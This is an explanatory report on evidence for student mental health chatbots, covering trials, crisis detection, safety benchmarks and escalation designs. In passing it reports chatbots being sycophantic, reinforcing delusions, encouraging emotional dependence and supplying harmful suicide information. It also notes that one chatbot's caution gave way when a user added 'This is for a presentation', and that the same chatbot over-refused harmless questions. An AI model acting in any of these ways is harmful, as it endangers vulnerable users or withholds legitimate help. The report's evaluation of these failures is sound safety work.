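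The depression result is better evidence because group therapy did work for depression, with its members finishing 1.25 points better than the waiting list in the July paper's analysis. Kai users finished 0.65 points better than group therapy, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.30 points in Kai's favor. This was not significant under the strict threshold the researchers had adopted for testing several outcomes, so they did not claim that Kai was better. But the interval makes it very unlikely that Kai was worse, and Kai would have met a non-inferiority margin as small as half a point if the researchers had set one. This is reasonable evidence that, over 12 weeks, Kai was no worse for depression than therapy in groups of 20. By the follow-up, group therapy's advantage over the waiting list was no longer significant.

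News reports misstated these findings. HCPLive reported in its headline that Kai matched group therapy for anxiety, but Kai did better. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Kai users had better results than group therapy participants for both anxiety and depression, but the trial did not show this for depression.

### Students who got worse while they waited

The table also shows where Kai's advantage came from. Its users' anxiety fell by 0.91 points while the waiting list's rose by 1.16:

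0.91 + 1.16 = 2.07 points

More than half of the difference therefore comes from the waiting students getting worse, as does about half of the difference on depression. If Kai's users would otherwise have become more anxious too, the program still helped them by preventing that. But the advantage might be much smaller in a calmer country or semester, where waiting students stay the same or improve a little.

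The deterioration probably had much to do with the war. Shoshani told PsyPost that the trial took place during "a prolonged period of national stress and regional instability" (Dolan, 2026, *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*). She suggested to HCPLive that a weekly group may not have been enough for some students under such pressure. That is plausible, since students can use a chatbot on the night something frightening happens, while the group may not meet for days.

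Stress from the war doesn't fully explain the anxiety results. On the waiting list, only 8 of the 110 students with anxiety scores of 10 or more had dropped below 10 after three months, which is remarkably few given how often distressed volunteers recover on their own. Yet post-traumatic stress scores fell slightly in all three groups, and more than half of the waiting students who started above the cutoff dropped below it. A war that made students more anxious would probably have worsened these symptoms too. Some students may also have rated their worries as more severe because they were disappointed at not getting the app.

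Kai's users improved by less than a point on average, and Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told The Washington Times that it was not clear whether they felt less anxious or depressed. Huang and colleagues cite 3 to 4 points as the smallest change on the GAD-7 that matters to a patient. Both the average improvement and the gap between the groups fell well short of this. The many students who dropped below 10 are a stronger argument for Kai, but most participants had mild symptoms at the start, and only 28% of the Kai group began at 10 or more on anxiety. The trial also excluded students who had acute suicidal thoughts, were in therapy or took psychiatric medication, and a counseling center would see many such students.

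### Who ran the trial, and who was on call

Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes Kai, and a professor at Reichman University. The Jerusalem Post describes the study as a collaboration with the company. According to Hurroz's *Times Are Changing*, a post by the maker of a journaling app, two of the authors hold shares in Kai.ai. Shoshani has been fairly restrained in interviews, telling HCPLive that she would not describe the result as AI being "better than therapy".

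Registration is supposed to limit how far such interests can shape a result, because researchers publicly commit to a plan before they begin. This trial was registered late. According to the July paper, data collection began on April 10, 2025, but the ISRCTN trial registry entry, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), dates from May 12 and is not marked as prospective. The entry also lists substance use as one of six primary outcomes and includes a prediction that Kai will reduce it. The published abstract lists only the other five, and the July paper has no results for substance use. A university considering licensing Kai could reasonably ask the company why that outcome is missing.

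Licensed clinicians supported Kai during the trial. The software screened every message for signs of acute distress, and the clinicians reviewed flagged conversations in real time and could contact the student. A press release on EurekAlert! describes a human support team available 24 hours a day. The trial therefore compared group therapy with a chatbot plus clinicians on call. A university that bought the program without the clinicians would be buying something the trial did not test. The support team also costs money and needs clinicians, who are already scarce, though a few can presumably monitor many students if alerts are rare.

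### Fewer students intending to seek therapy

Shoshani and colleagues also asked students whether they intended to seek therapy. Hurroz writes that about three in ten students in each group intended to at the start, and that twelve weeks later the share had fallen among Kai users, risen among students on the waiting list and stayed about the same in group therapy. His post doesn't give exact figures. The researchers had predicted in the registry that Kai users would report less intention to seek therapy than the other two groups, and that improved mental health would explain the difference.

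A student who feels better has less reason to see a therapist, and the changes in both groups' symptoms fit this explanation. Waiting students got worse and more of them wanted help, while Kai users got somewhat better and fewer of them wanted it. This would be the ideal outcome for a counseling center with a full schedule, since students who no longer needed appointments would free them for others.

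Kai may instead have made students comfortable enough to stop looking for help they still needed, which the researchers themselves suggest, according to Hurroz. This would matter most for students who were still unwell. In the July paper, 40 of the 92 Kai users who began with clinical levels of anxiety were still above the cutoff after 12 weeks, as were 53 of the 99 who began with clinical levels of depression. If the intention to seek therapy fell only among students who had recovered, there is little to worry about. If it fell just as much among those who were still unwell, Kai was putting some of them off treatment. The researchers have the data to check this, and the result would be one of the more useful things they could publish.

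Shoshani and colleagues found that Kai reduced anxiety by 2.9 points among the lonelier students and 1.1 among the less lonely. The loneliest students wrote almost 2,500 words a week to it, about twice as many as the least lonely. Students with few people to talk to may be the ones a counseling center fails to reach, and Kai evidently helped them, but they are also the most likely to settle for a chatbot's company. Shoshani and colleagues cite studies in which strong attachment to a chatbot went with growing loneliness or less interest in other people.

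Students often plan to see a counselor and never do, so the fall in intention could overstate the effect on actual treatment. Finding out whether chatbots reduce the counseling students receive would require appointment records rather than questionnaires.

### The missing comparison with individual counseling

The registry entry describes a second experiment that would test substitution much more directly. Students would get Kai, a place on a waiting list, or three months of weekly individual sessions at the university's own counseling service. That is about twelve sessions, more than most American students get, so this would be a demanding test for Kai.

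The ISRCTN registry has no results for the second experiment. Its entry, last updated in April 2026, lists the whole study as completed but links to only one results article, the one on group therapy. It also gives the total enrollment as 995, which is the number in the group therapy trial alone. Most likely the second experiment had not enrolled anyone by then. If it did take place, its results matter more than anything Kai's makers have published so far, and a long delay in publishing them would be a reason for suspicion.

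### An app with a human coach at 26 colleges

A much larger American trial, led by Michelle Newman of Penn State, compared software with a referral, which is what a college can usually offer a distressed student. *Population-Based RCT of a Digital Cognitive-Behavioural Guided Self-Help Intervention* (2026) reports the results. Twenty-six colleges and universities emailed all their students an invitation to a mental health screening, and 39,194 students completed it. The researchers then randomly assigned 6,205 students who had, or were at high risk of, anxiety, depression or an eating disorder to receive either a self-help program based on CBT or a referral to whatever care their college provided, such as the counseling center.

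The main outcome was whether a student had any of these disorders. HealthDay's *Digital therapy app improves mental health of college students* (2026) gives odds ratios of 0.80 at six weeks, 0.77 at six months and 0.82 at two years, where a figure below 1 favors the program. Odds are the number of students with a disorder divided by the number without. If half of the referred students had a disorder at six months, the odds would be 1, and an odds ratio of 0.77 would mean

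0.77 / (1 + 0.77) = 43.5%

of students in the program's group, or six to seven fewer in every 100. That is a modest benefit, but it was still there two years later. Symptoms of depression, general and social anxiety, and eating disorders also improved more in the group offered the program.

The groups differed far more in whether students got any help at all. In the group offered the program, 74.4% took up services, compared with 30.2% of those with a referral. The difference in uptake could produce the whole result even if the program were much weaker than counseling. Suppose that counseling cures 20 of every 100 students who attend and the program cures only 10 of every 100 who use it. For 100 students in each group:

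referral: 30.2 × 0.20 = 6.0 students recover

program: 74.4 × 0.10 = 7.4 students recover

The trial shows that offering the program to students who screen positive does more good than telling them where to find help, even though any given student would have done twice as well with a counselor. Most of the students given a referral never got counseling, so the trial does not show that the program is as good as counseling.

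Human coaches guided students through the program, which ran on SilverCloud, a commercial self-help platform, so this isn't evidence about chatbots alone. *Training, supervision, and experience of coaches offering digital guided self-help* describes how the trial prepared the coaches. A student who skips a week of lessons may come back because a coach has noticed. Since every student offered the program was also offered a coach, we can't tell from the trial how many would have kept going without one. A chatbot might do part of the coach's job, but someone would have to test that.

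The trial is still useful to a university that wants students to use a chatbot. Its 74.4% uptake is far above the roughly 8% of surveyed Furman first-years who regularly used Wayhaven, though taking up a service is a looser standard than using it regularly. Newman's team offered help to students who were not already in treatment and whose answers had just shown that they might need it. In WashU's *Study finds digital therapy app improves student mental health*, Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of the researchers, says that many students wait until a crisis to contact the counseling center, and that pairing the screening with immediate access lets them act sooner. A university could offer a chatbot in the same way, but it would need to be ready for students whose answers show that they are in danger.

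## Recognizing a student in crisis

A counselor who hears a student mention suicide can ask a question, watch the student's face and decide immediately what to do. A chatbot has only the text, and no human will step in unless software first flags the message. Developers have four main ways to detect a crisis: a list of keywords, a trained classifier, a second language model that reads the conversation, and direct questions from a standard suicide screen.

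Four imaginary students show why it is hard to recognize a crisis from messages. Ana writes, "I gave my roommate my guitar. I won't need it next semester," and she is planning to kill herself. Ben writes, "this problem set makes me want to die lol," and is in no danger. Chloe is writing an essay on Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* and pastes in the hero's suicide letter. Dev never brings up death, but over an evening of asking for help with coursework, he mentions that he isn't sleeping, has no appetite, has missed a week of classes and has stopped answering his friends. A perfect detector would flag Ana and Dev but not Ben or Chloe.

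### From keywords to direct questions

The simplest detector compares each message with a list of phrases such as "suicide" or "want to die" and sends an alert if any match. It is fast and cheap to run, and a clinician can read the whole list in a few minutes. But it gets all four students wrong, flagging Ben and Chloe, who use the listed words, and missing Ana and Dev, who don't. Adding phrases doesn't help much, because a list broad enough to include "won't need it" would also flag students selling textbooks. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that many chatbots rely heavily on keywords and stock crisis scripts, which can fail when the risk is subtle.

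A trained classifier learns from examples instead. People label a large number of messages as risky or not. A model then turns each message into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The classifier learns which numbers tend to go with risky messages, then scores each new message and flags any that score above a threshold the developer has chosen. A classifier trained on plenty of exaggeration will probably not flag Ben's message. It may well flag Chloe's, since Werther's letter, taken by itself, is a suicide note.

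A classifier can learn only the distinction its labelers drew. In October 2023, Campellone, Flom and colleagues tested an experimental generative version of Woebot, whose classifier they describe in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*. The labelers looked for messages in which the user "expresses clear intent to harm themselves or others" or refers to having recently done so. Ana expresses no clear intent, so a classifier that did not flag her would be working as designed.

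A classifier that scores one message at a time will also miss Dev, since none of his remarks is alarming alone. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Slingshot AI, found a real case like this among users of the company's chatbot, Ash. One user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colors for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag the messages. The language model conducting the conversation had access to the earlier explanation, so it recognized the code and gave crisis resources.

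This is the main argument for having a second language model read the whole conversation. A developer might instruct it to judge whether the student shows signs of suicidal thoughts and explain why, then run it several times and count how often it answers yes. It can recognize that Chloe is writing an essay, and it might connect Dev's remarks if he makes them in one conversation or the program keeps a memory. But context can also mislead it, because a student who presents a real suicide plan as a short story for a writing class looks a lot like Chloe.

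Reading every conversation this way is slow and expensive, so some developers put a cheap classifier first. In Ash, an embedding-based model flags possible cases and a language model then checks them. Two measures describe how well such a chain works. Sensitivity is the share of students at risk whom the detector flags, and specificity is the share of students not at risk whom it leaves unflagged. Suppose that the first stage flags 95% of the students at risk and 10% of everyone else. The second stage then confirms 95% of the real cases it receives and, wrongly, 20% of the others:

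sensitivity = 0.95 × 0.95 = 90%

specificity = 1 − (0.10 × 0.20) = 98%

The second stage removes four-fifths of the false alarms but also discards a few real cases. It cannot recover anyone the first stage missed, because it never receives those messages.

The fourth method is to ask the student directly about suicide. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a common screen, covers wishes to be dead, thoughts of suicide, method, intent, plan and past attempts, in that order. The ninth question of the PHQ-9 is a shorter alternative. One plain question would clear up Ben's and Chloe's cases in seconds and give Ana an opening she may want. The Joint Commission, which accredits health care organizations, already requires American mental health services to screen everyone aged 12 or older with a validated tool (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations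 with AI assistants*).

Screening fails when students answer untruthfully or the chatbot never asks. The result also goes out of date, since a student who truthfully answers no on Monday may be in danger by Thursday. Even professionals often misjudge risk. Peart and colleagues cite British data on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. Chatbots may have an advantage in getting students to disclose, since in another study they cite, people who believed that a virtual interviewer was fully automated were less afraid to disclose than those who thought a person was controlling it.

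### Why most alerts are false

A detector with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity sounds accurate. Suppose that it monitors 10,000 users in a week, 50 of whom are at acute risk:

students found = 50 × 0.90 = 45

students missed = 50 − 45 = 5

false alarms = 9,950 × 0.02 = 199

share of alerts that are real = 45 / (45 + 199) = 18%

More than four in five alerts are for students who are not at acute risk. The detector wrongly flags only 2% of such students, but they outnumber students at acute risk 199 to 1. If each alert takes a staff member half an hour, the week's 244 alerts take 122 hours, about the clinical time of five counselors who each spend 24 hours a week with clients.

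The result depends heavily on the base rate, or how common the danger is. According to Peart and colleagues, OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At that rate, 15 of the 10,000 users would be at risk, and only 6% of the alerts would be real. The share of real alerts would be much higher among people who have just sought therapy. Headway, a mental health care company, found that 18.6% of 189,225 new patients reported some suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9 at their first visit, and 2.1% had them nearly every day. If the same detector were used to find that 2.1%, about half its alerts would be real. A vendor's accuracy figures from a clinic are therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a university would get from a chatbot open to all its students.

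Developers can move the threshold, but they then trade missed students for staff time. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two use made-up but plausible figures for the same detector at a lower and a higher threshold:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Found | Missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 96% | 94% | 48 | 2 | 597 | 7% | 323 |
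| Middle | 90% | 98% | 45 | 5 | 199 | 18% | 122 |
| High | 70% | 99.6% | 35 | 15 | 40 | 47% | 38 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds ten more students, at about 8 extra hours per student. Lowering it from middle to low finds three more, at about 67 hours each. A counseling center has to take those hours from other students, some of whom are also at risk. Staff see every false alarm but may never hear of the students the detector missed, so the drawbacks of a low threshold are easier to notice than those of a high one.

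A single campus would have far fewer alerts. If 800 students used the chatbot each week and the rate of risk were the same, four would be at acute risk, and staff would spend about 10 hours a week on some 20 alerts. The detector would miss one at-risk student roughly every two and a half weeks.

Slingshot faced the same trade-off when it audited Ash. Stamatis and colleagues drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and had a language model read each one four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If at least one reading found something that Ash's own classifier had not flagged, psychologists reviewed the conversation. They received 276 conversations, of which 45 (16%) were real cases. The psychologists could not keep up with that many, so for another 10,000 conversations from December the researchers required three positive readings out of four. That left 68 to review, of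 which 35 (51%) were real cases.

The stricter rule seems to have done little harm. When the researchers rechecked the 318 September conversations with only one or two positive readings, they found none in which a user at risk had gone without crisis information.

### Safety in trials and in everyday use

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) tested Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth, in an early randomized trial of generative AI as a treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* covers 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, who received either Therabot or a place on a waiting list. Staff had to intervene 15 times over safety concerns, including expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected Therabot 13 times after inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

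These numbers are small for the amount of conversation. About 100 people used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff corrected it roughly once per 2,000 messages. For a university, the rate per user matters more. At the same rate, a chatbot with 1,000 users would need about 140 safety interventions and 120 corrections over a similar period. Most students are less ill than Therabot's participants, so a campus might need fewer. But the trial, like the Kai trial, tested a chatbot with staff ready to step in, and we can't infer from 15 interventions how many people were in danger without anyone noticing.

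*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a real-world pilot of Slingshot's model, Ash, and now covers use from May 2025 to September 2026. The pilot followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety and had no comparison group. Ash's classifiers flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises, and clinicians confirmed that all 76 were real and that Ash had directed the users to appropriate help. The researchers also checked a random sample of 1,200 sessions and found no crisis that the classifiers had missed.

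Finding no missed crises in a sample of 1,200 unflagged sessions is consistent, by the statistical rule of three, with crises in up to 0.25% of all unflagged sessions. With some 7,400 unflagged sessions, that would be as many as 19 missed crises. The classifiers caught 76, so their true sensitivity could be as low as 80%. The participants were also 42 years old on average, and students may express distress differently.

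The audit by Stamatis and colleagues gives a better idea of what each layer of protection adds. Their language-model judge flagged 800 of the 20,000 conversations, of which Ash's live classifier had already flagged 456. Psychologists found 80 real cases among the other 344. The classifier therefore caught at most 456 of 536 real cases, or 85%, assuming all 456 of its flags were correct. The chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed conversations. In the other three, users who mentioned self-injury received none, although two of them got crisis information in a nearby session.

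To test the judge, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing its verdicts. They found six real cases, all of which the judge had flagged. It had also wrongly flagged five other conversations, for a specificity of 99.2%. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere between 54% and 100%. All the users had agreed to share their data for research, so the sample may leave out those with the most to hide.

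Unlike this audit, most trials exclude the people a crisis detector is meant to identify. Hull and colleagues excluded anyone whose answers to the Columbia scale indicated active suicidal thoughts that needed immediate attention. Campellone and colleagues excluded people with a suicidal plan or intent, or an attempt in the past year. Both teams had good reason to be careful, as did the researchers in the Kai trial. But a trial with almost no suicidal participants can hardly measure missed crises, though it can measure false alarms well, and it can't show whether an hour with the chatbot calms a suicidal student or makes things worse. A finding of "no serious adverse events" is weak reassurance for a university that opens the same chatbot to every student, because the researchers screened out the people most likely to have one.

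### How chatbots answer suicidal messages

Researchers can test crisis responses without putting anyone in danger by writing the user's messages themselves or having software play the user. General-purpose chatbots have improved considerably on such tests. OpenAI reported in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that an October 2025 update reduced inadequate replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. The nonprofit Transluce also found improvement in a mental health evaluation published in August 2026, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. In that evaluation, recent models almost never encouraged suicide or helped with it, and they directed users to human support more often than older models did.

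The remaining failures often begin with a practical request. According to Transluce, recent models will still write fiction about suicide when the details suggest the user is writing about themselves, and they occasionally help with farewell notes. Chloe's innocent essay and a disguised disclosure can look nearly identical, but a chatbot that refused every such request would be useless to literature students. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026), an Axios newsletter on the results, points out that a chatbot may urge someone to seek support and supply the harmful material in the same reply. A test that only checks for a hotline number would pass that reply.

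How a student reaches the model also matters. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout in March 2026 with 30 questions about suicide. The study asked each question 100 times through the public app and 100 times through the application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build products on a model. For the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous to answer, the models gave a direct answer 4.6% of the time in the apps and 24.8% through the API. For the next most dangerous group, the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%.

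A company that builds a campus chatbot on one of these models would start from the API's behavior and have to add its own protections. Transluce found a smaller gap, judging the consumer apps to be no safer in general than the API apart from their banners with crisis resources. The two studies measured different things, since Cantor and colleagues asked single questions and Transluce scored 14 kinds of behavior over whole conversations. In either case, a vendor cannot cite ChatGPT's safety record as evidence that its own product is safe just because it uses the same model.

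Purpose-built chatbots can be better than general-purpose ones at withholding dangerous answers. Stamatis and colleagues gave several models a published set of prompts about suicide and self-harm. Ash, a purpose-built chatbot, gave a potentially harmful reply to 0.4% of them, compared with 8.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, 12% for GPT-5 and 29% for GPT-5.2. When the user added "This is for a presentation", Ash's rate rose to 10%, so its caution was easier to get past than the 0.4% figure suggests. Ash was also cautious about harmless questions, directly answering only about 5% of those in the lowest risk category, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year. A psychology student would find that frustrating, and a student who can't get an answer about a statistic may not try again with something personal.

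*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies from 2021 to 2025, cites a test of older commercial chatbot apps by Pichowicz and colleagues. In that test, 48% of the apps never directed a suicidal user to emergency services.

Withholding harmful information is only part of a good response. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) uses 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm in which clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side. They also listed what a good reply to each should contain and weighted each item by importance. A model's score is the weighted share of these items that its replies contain. In results published in October 2026, the best of 25 models, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, the median model 71.4%, and the lowest, Llama 4 Maverick, 41.2%. Muse Spark 1.2 led partly because it wrote the longest replies, and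 it dropped to seventh place when the researchers adjusted for length.

The models were much better at avoiding harm than at helping. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for harmlessness but only 46% of those for de-escalation, meaning steps to reduce the person's distress. Scores barely changed with urgency, averaging 70.0% when the user was planning suicide or self-harm and 71.9% when the user was already acting on it.

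Rein and colleagues emphasize that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it left out at least one step the clinicians wanted for connecting the user with help. This is less serious than it sounds, because 94.5% of a sample of 200 such conversations contained some route to human help, such as a crisis line. But a generic hotline number at the end of a long reply may do little for a student like Ana.

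Llama 4 Maverick's results also suggest a reason to separate detection from conversation. As a chatbot, it met 20.2% of the criteria for recognizing a crisis. Yet it was also one of three models in the panel whose grading agreed best with clinicians', out of 455 panels tested. The comparison is loose because the model was grading replies against a list, not looking for risk. Still, a model may detect more when told what to look for than when trying to be helpful in conversation.

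Most of these tests use language models as graders, which saves time but may make the grading too lenient. In a 2025 test, ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all rated replies to suicidal people as more appropriate than experts did, according to the review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*. Rein et al. and Cantor et al. both checked their graders against humans and found good agreement.

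### Distress that emerges over many messages

Peart and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to students like Dev. With three mental health support workers from London, they wrote a conversation of 21 user messages about everyday matters, such as replying to a friend and cooking with what is in the kitchen. They then added five remarks that suggested depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well". In one version all five remarks came in the last message, and in the other about every fifth message contained one. The support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond by the end, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. The table shows the share of conversations in which each model met their standard in June and July 2026.

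| Model | Remarks together | Remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the remarks were spread out, so the drop reflects a weakness in the models, though its size depends partly on the strict standard. GPT-5.5 at least suggested some support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but usually less firmly than the support workers wanted. Grok 4.3 at least suggested some support in 31% and did not address the distress at all in 57%.

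The grader was a Claude model, which might have scored other Claude models too favorably. One of the researchers scored 80 replies by hand, and those scores closely matched the grader's. Such bias also would not explain why GPT-5.5 fell from 59% to 3%. A more serious limitation is that Peart and colleagues used the API with no added instructions and with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. ChatGPT's safeguards might have caught more. OpenAI has since published its own mental health tests of newer models in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

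This weakness matters a lot for students who use one chatbot for coursework and everything else. They may never start a conversation about their mental health, and the signs of a crisis will be scattered among requests for help with statistics. Recognizing a crisis is easier for a chatbot built for mental health support, because a student who opens one has already signaled that something is wrong.

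It is also hard to establish when a chatbot should have reacted. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to judge the safety of each turn in a conversation. The clinicians agreed well about the final reply, but their agreement on individual turns was barely better than chance. Dev's fourth remark might worry one counselor and not another. Developers can't train a detector to react at the right moment until experts agree on when that is.

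### Other harmful replies

A chatbot can also harm students who are not suicidal. Language models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. When a student who has failed a midterm writes, "I'm going to flunk out," a sycophantic chatbot might reply that it makes complete sense to feel that way and help the student plan for leaving college, instead of offering a CBT exercise.

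A chatbot's agreement is most dangerous when a student is losing touch with reality. A student who believes that a professor is hiding messages in the lecture slides needs a doctor, but a chatbot may help them decode the slides instead. Transluce found that GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of its simulated conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%, depending on the model. This is a large improvement, but the upper end is still high. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases.

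Long conversations may bring out more of these problems. Rein and colleagues had testers hold 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and try to provoke bad behavior. They recorded a violation in 18 of them, most often sycophancy (15), followed by encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing psychosis (10 each). Ordinary conversations would go wrong less often because users aren't usually trying to provoke violations. But an unhappy student talking late into the night may unintentionally prompt the same behavior.

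Some bad replies are too minor for safety rules to catch. In the Woebot trial, Campellone and colleagues reviewed 2,207 generated replies, and none broke rules such as those against diagnosing or giving medical advice. Yet when one user wrote only that they were hungover, the reply said this can mean "having a good time and creating memories". A campus counselor might want to ask how often the student gets hungover. Safety filters can also fail in odd ways. One model tested by Rein and colleagues returned a blank reply in 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

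Dependence is harder to measure because it develops over weeks. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 papers, 36 of them on dependence. These 36 link heavy emotional reliance on chatbots to social withdrawal and worse mental health, but most of the evidence is correlational, and lonely people may simply use chatbots more. The same doubt applies to a four-week study of 981 people, cited by Peart and colleagues, in which the heaviest daily users were lonelier and socialized less. A three-week experiment they also cite comes closer to showing a cause. Participants assigned to a deliberately sycophantic chatbot became almost as willing to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

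Users report both help and harm from chatbots. Mental Health UK surveyed 2,000 British adults in late 2025, according to Peart and colleagues. Among those who had used a chatbot for their mental health, 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis, 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide, and 9% said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. Users can't know what would have happened without the chatbot, so both the benefits and the harms are uncertain, but the harms are too common for a university to treat as isolated incidents.

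A suicide detector would not flag dependence, because a student who keeps coming back for reassurance, the habit that worries Wayhaven's co-founder, may never write anything alarming. To notice this, a developer would have to look at patterns of use, such as how often the student returns to the same worry and at what hour. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its safety tests in October 2025, but a counseling center can't use a test run before release to identify which of its students have stopped seeing friends.

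## What happens after an alert: escalation, triage and confidentiality

After a detector flags a message, most chatbots display a crisis number, perhaps with a button that dials it, and leave the student to make the call. In other systems, a person joins the conversation, phones the student or sends somebody to their door. Escalation, the passing of a student from the chatbot to a human or a crisis service, can therefore take almost no staff time or a great deal. The more active designs also require somebody to know who the student is, which conflicts with the anonymity some services promise.

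### From a phone number to a knock on the door

The designs in this table run from the least active to the most active. A university can combine several.

| Design | Who acts | How fast | Hours | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis number on the screen | The student | When the student calls | All | The student never calls |
| One-tap call or text | The student, then a crisis worker | Seconds, plus any queue | All | The student doesn't tap, or the line is busy |
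| Offer of an appointment | The student and the counseling center | Next opening | Booking at any hour, help in office hours | Too slow for acute danger |
| Live handover | A clinician on duty | Minutes | Only when staffed | Nobody is free, or the student leaves |
| Alert to campus staff | A counselor, who contacts the student | Minutes to days | Office hours, unless someone is on call | Nobody reads the alert, or it carries no name |
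| Welfare check | Campus police or emergency services | As long as it takes to find the student | All | Wrong address, or a frightened student |

Common Sense Media, a children's media nonprofit, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to test several of these designs for *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026). The testers used accounts for children aged 8 to 15, so the results apply only loosely to university students. One consumer app repeatedly urged users in danger to contact a crisis line but never gave a number. The public version of Wysa, the chatbot that the University of the Western Cape offers its students, responded to suicidal messages with choices that included "You misunderstood." When testers chose that option, the conversation moved on without another check. Wysa also failed to retrieve a safety plan, a list of warning signs, calming activities and contacts for use in a crisis, that a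 tester had made earlier the same day.

A one-tap button saves the student from copying a number. Wayhaven's button offers both the 988 lifeline and the Crisis Text Line, according to Reyes-Portillo and colleagues. The text option helps students who can't face a phone call or have a roommate asleep nearby. A button can also help people whose crisis the software doesn't detect. Wysa's *AI Detects 82% of Mental Health App Users in Crisis* (2024), a company press release, reports that users themselves opened the crisis tools in 18% of cases.

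Services with human staff did better in the tests. At Sonar, which serves schools and health organizations, human coaches write every message to a young person, while AI suggests replies and flags concerns. When testers simulated an eating disorder and psychosis, Sonar's staff phoned the emergency contact and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. The coach kept talking to the tester and told them about the call. But each coach averages about 15 active conversations an hour and sometimes handles 30 or more, and Common Sense Media warns that coaches could start approving the AI's suggestions without much thought.

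Alongside, a chatbot for schools, alerts staff instead. It asks the student fixed safety questions, explains that the counselor will see the answers but not the earlier chat, and invites the student to add a message. The counselor then receives a text with a link. But in at least one test, the system labeled a disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", and a busy counselor could easily have skipped it. Alongside belongs to TimelyCare, which provides remote counseling to students at Austin and Harvard, so similar designs may well reach universities.

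A university could not copy the schools' procedure unchanged, because most of its students are adults. Calling a parent is not the obvious next step, and for some students it would make things worse. If a student doesn't answer the phone, staff may have to send someone to check on them. Sonar contacts the local authorities when it cannot reach an emergency contact. On a campus, this could mean a police officer going to a student's residence hall, which may save a life but can also frighten a student who was only venting. Other students will hear about it and may be more careful about what they type.

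### One disclosure at 2 a.m.

Suppose Ana, the imaginary student who gave away her guitar, is talking to a chatbot at 2 a.m. It asks whether she is thinking about suicide, and she says yes.

If the chatbot is an anonymous app, it displays a crisis line number and a prompt to call by 2:01. She might tap the number and be talking to someone a few minutes later, or she might write a safety plan, do a breathing exercise and fall asleep. If she closes the app, nothing else happens. Nobody at the counseling center knows that she wrote anything when it opens at nine.

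In a staffed service, a clinician is on duty and has the name, phone number and residence hall Ana gave when she signed up. The alert arrives at 2:01, and the clinician reads her last few messages and phones her at 2:10. If she answers, they talk, and the clinician books her a crisis appointment for the morning. If she doesn't, the clinician asks campus police to go to her room, and they arrive at about 2:30. This can still fail if Ana has changed rooms or gone home for the weekend, or if the clinician is already on the phone with another student.

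A university could also buy the alerts without paying anyone to read them at night. Ana's alert would then wait in an inbox for seven hours. If she came to harm, the unread alert might also matter in court. This could be worse than the anonymous app, because Ana might reasonably think somebody had seen her answer and was about to call.

Night coverage matters because, in Wysa's data, 31% of crisis incidents occurred between 6 p.m. and midnight and another 28.1% after midnight. The data cover users of all kinds, and students probably keep later hours than the average user.

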